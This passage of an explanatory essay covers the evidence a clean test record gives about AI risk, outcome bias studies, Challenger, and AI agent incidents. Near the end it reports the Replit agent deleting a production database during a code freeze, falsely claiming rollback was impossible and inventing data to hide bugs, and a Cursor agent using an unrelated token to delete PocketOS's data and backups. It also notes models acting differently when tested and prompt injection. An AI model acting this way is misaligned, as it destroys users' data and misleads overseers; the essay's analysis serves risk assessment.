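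A clean record becomes stronger evidence than a single harmful output when harm is more common. If the two models' rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, a clean record over 520 prompts favours the safer model by about 14 to 1. A single harmful output also favours the safer model, but only by about 7 to 1, because the riskier one would usually produce about five. With this many prompts, the clean record is the stronger evidence whenever the riskier model's rate is above about 1 in 750.

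Kaur therefore thinks critics who dismiss safety benchmarks as nearly worthless go too far. A few hundred prompts can provide a lot of evidence about common harms but little about rare ones, since a model that does harm on 1 in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of getting through 520 without doing any. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, and such a model would still get through it without doing harm 12% of the time.

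The amount of evidence a team needs also depends on the stakes. Suppose releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as costly as an unnecessary delay, and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing. On Kaur's calculation, the evidence then has to favour the safer failure rate over the riskier one by 100 to 1. If the safer rate is half the riskier one, that takes 915 clean prompts when the riskier rate is 1 in 100, and about 92,000 when it is 1 in 10,000.

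These comparisons are all about how often harm happens. If the question is instead whether a system can do a particular harmful thing at all, a single reproduced failure is far stronger evidence than any record without failures. If the retailer's agent deletes a table in a test copy of the database, the team knows the agent's permissions allow deletion.

A test is most informative when sound and unsound systems respond to it very differently. In one of Kaur's examples, a skilled tester's campaign gets harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A campaign that gets none is therefore nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. Passive testing would need about 4,400 prompts without harmful output to match that evidence if unsafe models respond harmfully to 1 in 1,000 prompts and safe models to 1 in 2,000.

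A high success rate against unsafe models does not by itself make a campaign's failure strong evidence of safety. If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of safe models, one failed attempt favours safety by only 1.5 to 1. If it succeeds equally often against both, a failed attempt is not evidence either way.

A team can measure how well a test catches faults by trying it on a system it knows to be faulty. The retailer could build a copy of its agent with the deletion permission left in and check whether its tests detect it. Kaur says AI companies routinely build reference models of this kind but almost never report how often their tests catch them. She also warns against counting every probe in a campaign as a separate test. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial.

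### How much progress a failure erases

A clean record from single attempts can support very different claims about a long series of attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows this with tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task. The testers divide the task into milestones, start the agent from a prepared position before each one, and check whether it passes that milestone. Success is the bad outcome here, so a clean sheet means the agent never passed a milestone.

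Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues take their example from a 2024 evaluation of two early Gemini models. The task had four milestones, and each model failed all ten unguided attempts at every milestone. They ask how many attempts an agent with those forty failures could make before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, and 10 if the agent keeps each milestone it has passed.

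In the hardest case that the forty zeros cannot rule out, the agent passes each milestone with a probability of about 8.8%. If a failure erases all progress, the agent needs four successes in a row. The chance of such a streak from any given starting point is 0.088 to the fourth power, or about 1 in 16,600. A streak could start at 166 places in 169 attempts, which brings the total chance to just under 1%.

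If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, with any number of failures in between. Its chance of finishing is about 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven. In 169 attempts, it would almost certainly finish.

As long as the risk is small, doubling the number of attempts roughly doubles it if each failure erases the agent's progress. If the agent keeps its progress, doubling the attempts can multiply the risk by up to about 16, because all four milestones become easier to reach in time. Many agents keep their progress in files, memory or a half-finished job that the next run picks up. A team that clears all of this after a failed run can therefore conclude more from the same clean tests.

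The calculation assumes that the agent never does better in use than it did from the prepared positions, whatever has happened before. The tests do not check this assumption. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that estimates built from milestones can understate how often agents complete whole tasks. An agent may also find a route that skips a milestone.

A shared cause would make the estimate even less accurate. Suppose that in 8.8% of campaigns something makes every attempt succeed, such as a leaked password that opens every step, and that in all other campaigns every attempt fails. A tester who started a new campaign for each attempt would still see an 8.8% chance of passing each milestone. But the chance of passing all four in a row in one campaign would also be 8.8%, or about 1 in 11, instead of 1 in 16,600.

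### Conditions that deployments break

Besides independence, these calculations make three assumptions that are false in ordinary deployments: conditions stay the same, someone notices every failure, and nobody adapts to the test.

Conditions change when the mix of work changes. Suppose only 12 of the retailer's 600 requests were cancellations, and all 12 went well. That shows only that fewer than about 22% of cancellations go badly wrong. While cancellations are rare, this hardly affects the overall limit. If a new returns policy makes them half of all requests, the old limit of 0.5% no longer applies, and the record can't rule out an overall failure rate of more than 10%. A new model or new instructions can also make the old limit invalid.

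Littlewood and Strigini found no way to test a program in one setting and predict its reliability in another, and note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. AI tests can also differ from real use. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real messages from users of AI chatbots. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real messages. They may still resemble real attackers' messages, but she knew of no large public collection of such messages for comparison.

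If staff miss some failures, the upper limit on the failure rate has to be divided by the share they notice. If the retailer's staff spot only one in five serious failures, 600 requests without a known failure rule out rates above about 2.5%, not 0.5%. An agent can easily cause failures that staff miss. If it changes the address on the wrong customer's order, nobody may notice until the parcel goes missing, and even then staff may blame the courier.

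The last condition fails whenever someone has a reason to make the system misbehave. An attacker looks for a request that works and then sends it repeatedly, so a failure rate measured on ordinary customers, who aren't looking for weaknesses, puts no limit on how often the attack will succeed. A clean result is also weaker evidence than the formulas imply, Kaur notes, if the model behaves differently when it infers that someone is testing it.

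*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that no finite assessment can rule out an attacker who leaves the system alone until someone certifies it and interferes only afterwards. A stricter test does not solve this. After approving the system, a team that may face such an attacker therefore has to keep monitoring it or limiting what it can do.

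## Experiments on how people judge decisions whose results they know

People can know the odds and still judge a decision by its result, so better statistics will not eliminate outcome bias. Psychologists have tested for this bias by telling people about a decision, its odds and its result, and asking them to rate the decision.

Baron and Hershey ran five studies, published in 1988, with undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania. In every study, a decision's result affected how the students judged it.

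| Study | Subjects | What they judged | Effect of a good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Medical decisions | 0.7 points higher on a scale from −3 to 3 |
| 2 | 41 | Medical decisions | About 5 points higher for surgery chosen by a physician and 4 for surgery chosen by a patient, on a scale from −30 to 30 |
| 3 | 40 | Gambles for money | 9.9 points higher on the same scale |
| 4 | 29 | Physicians' decisions and competence | 2.9 points higher for decisions on the same scale, and 3.4 for competence on a scale from 0 to 100 |
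| 5 | 111 | Another student's choices | 18 of 56 trusted the student more after wins, against 5 of 55 after losses |

The differences in ratings are modest, at between 3% and 17% of the length of the scale.

### Surgery, gambles and cards

In one of the medical cases, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to operate. The students, who were told to judge the thinking behind the decision, rated it from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

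In another case, a physician chose between two diagnostic tests that Baron and Hershey had designed to be equally good overall, so the correct rating was 0. The students rated the choice close to 0 when the operation that followed succeeded and about −1.3 when it failed, so their error came mainly from knowing the bad result.

Each student in this study saw both versions of every case, some distance apart. Many remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, and 46% of the pairs received equal ratings. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the results into account. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven had rated the successes higher. Four of the eight said they had ignored the results, but all four had also rated the successes higher.

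The second study tested one explanation, that a result draws attention to the arguments that fit it. For example, a death on the operating table would make the risk of death seem a stronger argument against operating. The students' ratings of the arguments fitted this explanation when a physician chose surgery, but not when the patient chose it or when the decision was about a test. Attention therefore explains only part of the bias.

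In the same study, students made a larger error by favoring a test that could not change the treatment. A woman had a 5% chance of cancer, and she and her physician had agreed to treat it immediately only if the probability reached 20%. An X-ray would catch 80% of cancers but also raise a false alarm in 20% of healthy patients. Even a positive result would have raised the probability only to about 17%, so the physician was right to skip the X-ray. The students rated skipping it at −1.0 if the woman turned out to be healthy and −9.3 if she had cancer. They rated doing it at 16.8 and 11.2, respectively. A good outcome therefore added 6 to 8 points, while doing the useless test added 18 to 20. A reviewer could similarly be impressed by an approval step that can't stop anything dangerous.

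Someone judging a medical case might suspect that the physician knew something more, so the third study used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. When he gambled, the students rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, they rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Similarly, a team that keeps a slow approval step may look foolish after a rival drops it and has a month without incidents.

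In the fourth study, the students also predicted how competent the physician would be in future, and imagined that patients would use their predictions to choose a doctor. The instructions said that the physician never performed the operation and had no information that the students lacked. The bias remained when Baron and Hershey counted only the answers of students who said afterwards that results should not matter. Among those who thought results should matter, some treated luck as a personal trait. One wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

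In the last study, the person with the worse result had sometimes made the better decision. The subjects were students in Baron's class on thinking and decision making. Each imagined that another student was choosing between two decks of cards for both of them, and that a red card would win them $20 each. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other.

In one version, the student drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching made sense after a losing black card, which suggested that the unknown deck was short of red, but not after a winning red card. Yet 13 of the 29 subjects who read that the student won both times became more willing to let the student choose for them again, and one became less willing. When the student lost both times, 3 of 29 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

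### A larger replication

Twenty students are too few to measure the size of an effect well. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart surgery case from the first study with 692 people recruited online. They preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. Each person read only one version of the case, so nobody could compare the two results or repeat an earlier answer. Participants had to answer questions about the case correctly before rating the decision.

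| Who chose surgery | Rating after success | Rating after failure | Difference in 2023 | Difference in 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 | 0.90 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.25 |

The 2023 differences were 1.10 standard deviations for the physician and 0.77 for the patient, compared with 0.53 and 0.21 in the original study. Aiyer and colleagues warn against comparing these figures too closely, because participants in the original study saw both versions. But the bias is clear, and it may well be stronger when people see only one result, as they usually do outside a laboratory.

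In the replication, only 44 of the 705 people who finished the survey said that the result should not count. Those 44 still rated the decision 0.75 points higher after a success. Most people in the online sample took the result into account and thought they should, unlike most of Baron and Hershey's students, who had taken it into account despite saying that it should not count.

Some of them may have been reasoning sensibly. In the heart case, the physician may have known more than the reader, so a death could be a sign that he had overlooked something. That suspicion makes less sense when the patient decides, and the difference was smaller there. But it can't explain the whole bias, because there was nothing to overlook in the gambles and the difference was still large.

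Neither version of the surgery experiment included people who saw no result, so the experiment can't show whether success raised the ratings, failure lowered them, or both. It matters a lot for a team with an unsound design and a month without incidents whether good results raise ratings, and the evidence that they do is weaker than the overall size of the bias suggests.

### Responsibility after good and bad results

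Aiyer and colleagues also asked people to rate how responsible the physician or patient was for the decision to operate. They expected higher ratings after a failure but found the opposite: the average was 6.01 out of 7 after a success and 5.51 after a failure. The differences in these ratings did not explain the bias. In an exploratory analysis, people who read about a success were more inclined to think that most others would have chosen surgery too, which accounted for about 15% of the effect.

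A worse result made people hold hospital staff more responsible for an accident. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, gave 212 people descriptions of three fictional accidents, each with the findings of an investigation. For each reader, one accident ended with little or no harm, one with severe harm and one with a death, and the researchers varied which accident had which result. Ratings of the staff's responsibility for causing the accident, on a five-point scale, rose from 2.99 for little or no harm to 3.25 for a death.

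The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Aiyer and colleagues asked about responsibility for a choice, which can include credit, while Lea and colleagues asked about responsibility for an accident, which is closer to blame. Baron and Hershey had avoided the word "responsibility" for this sort of reason and asked about the quality of thinking instead.

The result had a bigger effect on how important people thought it was to investigate. Their ratings averaged 4.09 out of 5 when the patient suffered little or no harm and 4.73 when the patient died, although the events leading up to the accident were the same. The 41 participants with expertise in patient safety showed weaker effects than the public and other healthcare staff, but ten of them chose a punitive recommendation after a death, compared with six after little or no harm.

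### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of chance or a late intervention. Suppose the retailer's agent sends a command to delete the order table, and the command fails only because the database happens to be locked for maintenance. Someone who judges by results will count this as a success because no orders were lost, although it is strong evidence that the agent's permissions are dangerous.

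In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to either a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. The NASA group had experience with dangerous projects but made the same mistake as the students, rating the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, and significantly differently after a failure.

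In a second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley found that people who had information about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who did not. Getting through a danger can be a reason to lower one's estimate of it, so they checked whether the subjects had just revised the probability of failure. Their analysis suggests that the subjects felt safer without necessarily thinking that failure had become less likely. A team could therefore keep the same probability in its risk register after a near miss and still take more risks.

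How people interpret a near miss can reverse its effect. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the next danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. At the retailer, "the command failed" and "only the maintenance lock saved the table" describe the same event, but the second description is more likely to get someone to change the permissions.

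Whether a near miss caused visible damage can affect how people respond to the next threat. In Dillon and Tinsley's *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), some people read about an earlier hurricane near miss that had done no harm. They were less likely to protect themselves from the next hurricane than people who had read nothing, or whose near miss came with obvious bad consequences. Their general appetite for risk had not changed, but they had become more optimistic. AI agents can produce many near misses that look harmless, because a blocked or failed command often leaves only a line in a log.

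A decision can also get credit for a success it did not cause. Lewis and Simmons (2020), in *Prospective Outcome Bias*, asked 403 people to imagine paying $10 for ten extra tickets in a 100-ticket raffle with a $200 prize. The extra tickets never affected the result, but people who had won anyway rated the purchase more highly than people who had lost anyway. The comparison is imperfect because the winners had started with 60 tickets and the losers with 30, though the purchase raised the chance of winning by ten percentage points in both cases. A monitor that caught nothing may likewise get undeserved credit for a month without incidents.

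### From written cases to engineering teams

Nearly all of this evidence comes from vignettes, which are short written cases with invented results. Vignettes are good for showing that a bias exists, because the experimenter can change the result and keep everything else the same. But they can't show how often engineering teams approve unsound designs after a month without incidents, or how much of a team's confidence is unwarranted.

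Vignettes in these experiments often state the odds, but a real team has to estimate them, partly from its results. Some of the confidence a team gains from a month without incidents may therefore be justified. An experiment that states the odds removes this legitimate use of results, so it can't measure how that use combines with outcome bias in practice.

The people in these experiments also had little at stake. They judged a stranger's decision alone, in a few minutes, with no way to find out more. Engineers usually judge their own designs, under a deadline and with a reputation to protect, but they can read the logs and ask a sceptical colleague. These differences could make the bias larger or smaller. Baron and Hershey did not test how people judge their own decisions, but Lewis and Simmons cite later studies that found the bias in those judgements too, including among professional basketball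 coaches.

People may also rate a decision highly without acting on that rating. The near-miss experiments come closest to the retailer's situation because they measured later choices as well as opinions, and some of the subjects worked for NASA. But those choices were hypothetical ones about a hurricane or a space mission, so we can't use them to estimate how much sooner a software team would extend an agent's access.

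### Attempts to correct the bias

Telling people to ignore the result is the easiest remedy, but it may not achieve much. The students in Baron and Hershey's experiments showed the bias even when they agreed that results were irrelevant. Baron and Hershey concluded that understanding the problem is not enough to remove it, and suggested reviewing a bad decision from the decision-maker's viewpoint at the time. This is hard because people still remember the arguments that the result brought to mind.

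A reviewer can avoid this difficulty by rating the retailer's permissions before the pilot starts, when a month without incidents can't yet influence the rating. The reviewer may also keep that rating afterward, since many of Baron and Hershey's students stuck to their earlier answer when the same case came back with a different ending. That support is only indirect, because their earlier answers already reflected one result. The reviewer would still have to change the rating if the pilot uncovered a real fault.

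Comparing cases side by side can reduce or increase outcome bias, depending on the cases. Seeing the same decision with two different endings makes it obvious that only luck has changed, which may be one reason the effect was smaller in 1988 than in the replication. But in experiments that Ovul Sezer and colleagues published in 2016, people compared someone with good intentions and a bad result to someone with selfish intentions and a good one. They gave more weight to results than people who judged one person at a time did. Drawing attention to the intentions before revealing the results reduced the bias. A team is therefore probably better off asking how it would judge its own design after a disaster than comparing two designs by their first month's results.

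Another approach is to make people answer for how they decide. In a 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability makes people think more carefully and self-critically only under particular conditions. People need to know, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. The audience also needs a legitimate reason to ask, and should care about accuracy and about the process more than about a specific outcome. People tend to say what the audience wants to hear if they already know what that is, and to defend any view they have already committed to.

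A large experiment suggests that teams should not be judged by process alone. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (2017), Welton Chang and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to be held accountable for their reasoning, their accuracy, both or neither over a ten-month tournament. Those accountable for accuracy forecast better than those accountable for reasoning, and their lead grew over time, but those accountable for reasoning were better at sharing useful knowledge. Forecasters accountable for both were more accurate than those accountable for reasoning alone, and better at sharing knowledge than those accountable for accuracy alone.

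Forecasters, however, see the answers to many questions over ten months, so luck has a chance to even out and a good score is some evidence of skill. A team whose worst failure might come once in 5,000 runs gets almost no feedback on that failure. It makes sense to judge such a team by its results for frequent errors, such as wrong addresses, and by its process for rare ones, including whether anyone has restored the backup or tried to make the agent delete a table.

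Small prompts about accountability, the importance of a project or the need to avoid risk have also led MBA students and NASA managers to examine near misses more critically. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that NASA staff recorded and used near misses better when leaders emphasised safety and the significance of the work.

### Language models as judges

Language models, which teams increasingly use to review plans and score other agents' work, may also judge by results. Much of the relevant research is about hindsight bias rather than outcome bias. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) compares models' estimates before and after an event, with and without an instruction to ignore what happened. As the title indicates, asking a model for several estimates does not reliably remove its biases. The paper also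 cites a 2026 study by Matsuura and colleagues, in which models' comparisons of clinical timelines shifted with the outcome in a way consistent with hindsight bias.

Models can also fail to ignore information that should not affect their judgments. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that when a model scoring a piece of work could see an earlier score for it, the earlier score shifted the new one. The researchers tried remedies on one combination of model and task, and neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the shift.

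None of this shows whether a model that knows the odds would still rate a decision by its result. A team that uses a model as a reviewer can test this more easily than psychologists can test people, because a model in a fresh session doesn't remember the versions it has already rated. The team can write one description of a design, including its permissions and its chance of serious failure, and submit it many times, with some copies ending in a month without incidents and others in the loss of the order table. If the description already includes everything the result could reveal about the design, any consistent difference in the ratings is outcome bias. Copies with no result would show whether the good month raises the rating or the lost table lowers it.

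## Field studies and case histories of lucky results

Coaches and company boards have far more at stake than students who rate written cases. To find out whether coaches and boards also reward luck, researchers look for real situations in which chance made the difference between good and bad results. Many of these come from sport, and another involves the price of oil.

### Coaches after narrow wins and losses

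A basketball team that wins by one point has usually played about as well as one that loses by one. In *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (2015), Lars Lefgren, Brennan Platt and Joseph Price used this to test NBA coaches. They checked data on more than 20,000 games to see whether each coach changed his starting players for the next game.

Price wrote in Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game* that basketball coaches were 17 percent more likely to change their starting lineup after a close loss than after a close win. Yet teams that won or lost by a point had almost the same record over the five games before and the five games after. BYU News' *“Moral victories” might spare you from losing again* reports that coaches changed lineups after one-third of narrow losses and one-fourth of narrow wins. That makes a change about 33 percent more likely after a loss, perhaps a larger gap than Price's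 because the two accounts define a narrow game differently.

Free throws, the unguarded shots that follow some fouls, allow a stricter test because a coach has almost no influence over how well opponents shoot them. When opponents made 80% of their free throws instead of 70%, coaches were about half a percentage point more likely to change their starters. The effect is small, but it would be zero if coaches ignored luck.

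The economists also think coaches are too satisfied with narrow wins, especially in games they should have won easily. A one-point win should worry a strong favourite. An AI agent has had the same kind of narrow win if its deletion command fails only because the table happens to be locked.

An earlier version of the paper, by Lefgren, Platt and Price (2011), studied American football instead, using 5,661 games over 25 seasons. It measured strategy by how often a team passed the ball. If a team passed ten percentage points more than average and narrowly lost, it passed about 1.5 percentage points more than average the next week. After a narrow win, it passed 2.5 percentage points more, so coaches kept more of a strategy that had just won. In close games, the opponents' score affected a coach's attacking strategy about as much as his own team's score did, although the opponents' score depends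 mostly on the defence.

The paper models the bias as an extra step in Bayes' rule. The final margin already contains what the game revealed about the strategy, but a biased coach also multiplies the odds in its favour by some factor after a win and divides them by that factor after a loss. If the factor is 1.5 and the margin alone would leave him with even odds, he will be 60% confident in his strategy after a win and 40% confident after a loss. A coach who was nearly certain of his strategy beforehand would keep it either way, so the same bias would be harder to see in his decisions.

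The main rival explanation is that coaches are responding to their employers. *Outcome based accountability* (Lefgren, Platt and colleagues, 2019) shows that a team owner can get the best effort from a coach by basing the decision to fire him only on wins and losses, even though the margin is more informative. In thirty seasons of football data, a close loss made a coach 6 percentage points more likely to lose his job, and the margin made no significant further difference. A coach judged this way may change his line-up to show the owner that he is doing something. But BYU News reports that hasty changes lead to about one extra loss per season, so a coach who made them only to look active would be doing his team serious harm.

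A later test, *Replication* (2023), found the same pattern in the NBA, the top women's league, college basketball and American football, although the pattern had weakened over time in some cases. These results make a statistical fluke unlikely, but they don't show whether the coaches misjudge their strategies or are protecting their jobs.

### Shots that hit the post

In soccer, a few centimetres can decide whether a shot that hits the post goes in. Gauriot and Page (2019), in *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, compared players whose shots went in off the post or crossbar with players whose shots bounced out. They report in The Conversation that their data included more than 13,000 such shots, of which 2,387 went in. They matched each goal with misses from within 45 centimetres of the same spot on the field, and found no visible difference in skill between the two groups of players.

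Journalists gave the scorers much higher ratings for the match, and coaches gave them more playing time in the next one, although the scorers had not played better after the goal and there was no sign that they would play better in the next match.

A journalist may be rating what a player contributed, and a goal off the post counts as much as any other. This explains the ratings better than it explains the playing time, since a coach picking his next team should care how well a player is likely to play. The coach could be rewarding goals to encourage effort. Gauriot and Page reply that a lucky goal gives no information about effort beyond what the shot already gave, so rewarding it violates Holmström's informativeness principle.

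Lucky success can also bring resources that lead to more success. Gauriot and Page cite a study of young researchers in the Netherlands, in which those who just qualified for a grant were 50% more likely to become professors than those who just missed out. The grant winners had not published more in the years after the award, but they had won much more funding. A team whose agent has a month without incidents may get a bigger budget and wider access, which look like further signs that the design was good.

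### Executives and the price of oil

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001), in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, studied the 51 largest American oil companies from 1977 to 1994. No American executive controlled the price of crude oil, which fell sharply at the end of 1985 because Saudi Arabia decided to produce more. The economists estimated the part of each company's performance that the oil price could predict, then measured how much the chief executive's pay changed with that part. If boards ignored luck they could observe, pay would not change with it at all.

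Pay rose by about 2.15 percent for each percentage point that the oil price added to a company's accounting return, compared with about 0.8 percent for each percentage point of return in general. The first estimate is clearly above zero, but it is too imprecise to show that pay responded more to luck than to performance in general. When Bertrand and Mullainathan measured performance by shareholder wealth instead, the two effects were almost equal. They found similar results for 792 large corporations in many industries, using exchange rates and industry averages as measures of luck.

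A board may have good reasons to pay more in a boom. Rival companies may be offering more for experienced executives, or the board may want its chief executive to anticipate price changes and respond to them. Bertrand and Mullainathan prefer an explanation they call skimming, in which many executives in effect set their own pay and shareholders are less likely to notice a large pay package when the company is doing well. In support, they found that each additional large shareholder on the board reduced pay for luck by 23 to 33 percent, even though an executive's value to rival companies shouldn't depend on who sits on the board.

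Neither explanation requires anyone to mistake luck for skill, so although the study is good evidence that companies pay for luck, it is weak evidence of outcome bias. Skimming is still relevant to agent systems because the people who run an agent often write the report used to set its budget. They can take credit for a quiet month even if they don't think it shows the agent works well.

There were also signs in the oil data that boards reward good luck but forgive bad luck, and later researchers reported the same asymmetry. Daniel, Li and Naveen (2020), in *Symmetry in Pay for Luck*, ran more than 200 versions of the analysis on data from 1992 to 2014 and concluded that the asymmetry does not exist. They reproduced the earlier finding, but it disappeared after small changes in method. Their result does not contradict the broader finding that pay rises and falls with luck.

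### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the two booster rockets, and hot gas burned through it. The gas was never supposed to reach the rings, but engineers had found one eroded after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, and more damage after several later flights, all of which returned safely.

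In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan reconstructed how people at NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol had responded to the damage they found over those years. They formally recorded the risk, studied it, judged it acceptable and flew again. Each safe return widened the range of damage they regarded as normal. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In her account, they mostly followed the rules and were not knowingly gambling with lives.

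Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, described one of NASA's safety arguments in an appendix to the commission's report. On one flight, gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of one third of its radius. Tests had shown that a ring failed only when it was cut a full radius deep, so NASA claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. Because the beam was not supposed to crack, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

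When a shuttle returned safely with a damaged ring, its survival was weak evidence for the design, because a fairly dangerous shuttle would usually survive too. The erosion was much stronger evidence against the design, because the designers had not intended the ring to erode that way. People who took the safe return as proof of a safety margin gave more weight to the weaker evidence.

Challenger was lost on the shuttle program's 25th flight. By the rule of three, the 24 earlier flights without a loss ruled out only loss rates above about 1 in 8. Feynman reported that NASA's managers put the risk at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The program eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. At that rate, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is about 70%.

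In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow made the main criticism of Vaughan's account, that it puts too much weight on culture and too little on power. On the evening before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting for warmer weather because cold could stiffen the O-rings. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. The danger had not become normal to those engineers, and they lost the argument because other people had the authority to decide.

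Both accounts can be partly right. The managers had the power to overrule the objection, but the history of safe flights made it easier for them to do so, even though that history supported only weak conclusions. It also shifted the burden of proof. Engineers later testified that they had felt obliged to prove the launch unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe.

### Rehberger on AI agents

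In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* on his blog, Embrace The Red. The essay applies Vaughan's term to a gradual drift into relying too heavily on the output of language models, especially in agent systems. Rehberger considers these models unreliable and says system designs should treat them as untrusted. Companies instead treat them as dependable and leave out safeguards such as sandboxes, narrow permissions and human oversight. According to daily.dev's summary, a central point of the essay is that people mistake the absence of successful attacks for robust security.

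Rehberger worries most directly about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an agent will read. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) has similar worries. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a short comment on Rehberger's essay, he writes that ignoring safety rules can work fine "until it doesn't", and asks whether anyone will care about the problem until an attack causes real economic harm and makes headlines.

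A period without successful attacks is evidence of security only to the extent that attackers have tried and failed, and a team usually doesn't know how many attempts there have been. NASA could recover the shuttle boosters after each flight and measure the damage, but an agent that ignores a hidden instruction by luck may leave no record that anyone reads.

Someone who runs an agent without these safeguards may understand the danger and think the time saved is worth it, which is not the mistake Rehberger describes. The comparison with Challenger fits only if people have lowered their standards because nothing has gone wrong. That is hard to establish from outside, so Summer Yue's account of what happened to her inbox is useful. She said that weeks of good results had made her overconfident.

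### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, a service whose AI agent builds and runs software from plain-language requests. The agent deleted his production database, which held live data, even though he had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that it "went rogue again during a code freeze".

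The freeze was an instruction, and the agent could act against it. Lemkin complained in another post, quoted by The Stack, that the tool "ignores all orders". Separating the development database, where the agent could experiment, from the production database would have been a stronger safeguard. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent working in development had deleted production data, which "should never be possible". In the same post, reproduced by NDTV, he said the company had started introducing automatic separation over the weekend. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit also improved its rollback system and built a mode in which users can plan with the agent without risking live code.

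One safeguard did exist, a rollback that returns a project to an earlier state. The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and got the data back. Someone who relied on the agent's report would have concluded that the safeguard had failed.

Lemkin had already seen at least one lapse by the agent, as the "again" in his post shows, and NDTV reports his complaint that it kept hiding bugs by inventing data and reports. These failures were different from a deletion, but they were evidence that the agent did not reliably follow instructions, which gave reason to doubt that it would obey the freeze.

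### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On April 24, 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database and the backups stored with it in a single command to the company's hosting provider, Railway. The next day the founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, in which he blamed the agent, the provider and "an industry that markets AI safety faster than it ships it".

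By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate test copy of the system. When its credentials did not work, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It looked for another way to get access and found a token, a kind of password for software, in an unrelated file. Someone had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting production volumes and did not ask for confirmation. The deletion took about nine seconds.

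Several safeguards existed in some form. The staging environment kept the agent's task away from live data until the agent found a token that worked on both staging and live data. The backups could have repaired a damaged database, but they were in the same volume as the data and were lost with it. PocketOS kept operating from an older backup stored elsewhere, with large gaps in its data. The token's purpose doesn't show that anyone at PocketOS believed it could do nothing else.

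Some of the company's customers had subscribed for five years. Ordinary use would not have revealed these faults, however long they had been there. A token that can also delete a volume still adds domains normally, and a badly placed backup causes no trouble until someone needs it.

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Railway recovered it soon afterwards, as Leib (2026) reported on April 30 in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. According to Botcrawl, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the company kept several layers of backups and had changed its system so that commands like the agent's no longer delete data immediately.

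### What cases with bad endings cannot prove

The Replit and PocketOS accidents show that certain failures are possible. An engineer who reads about them can check whether her own agent could find a stray token and whether her backups would survive the loss of the volume they protect. Either fault would be direct evidence about her own design, however rare such accidents are.

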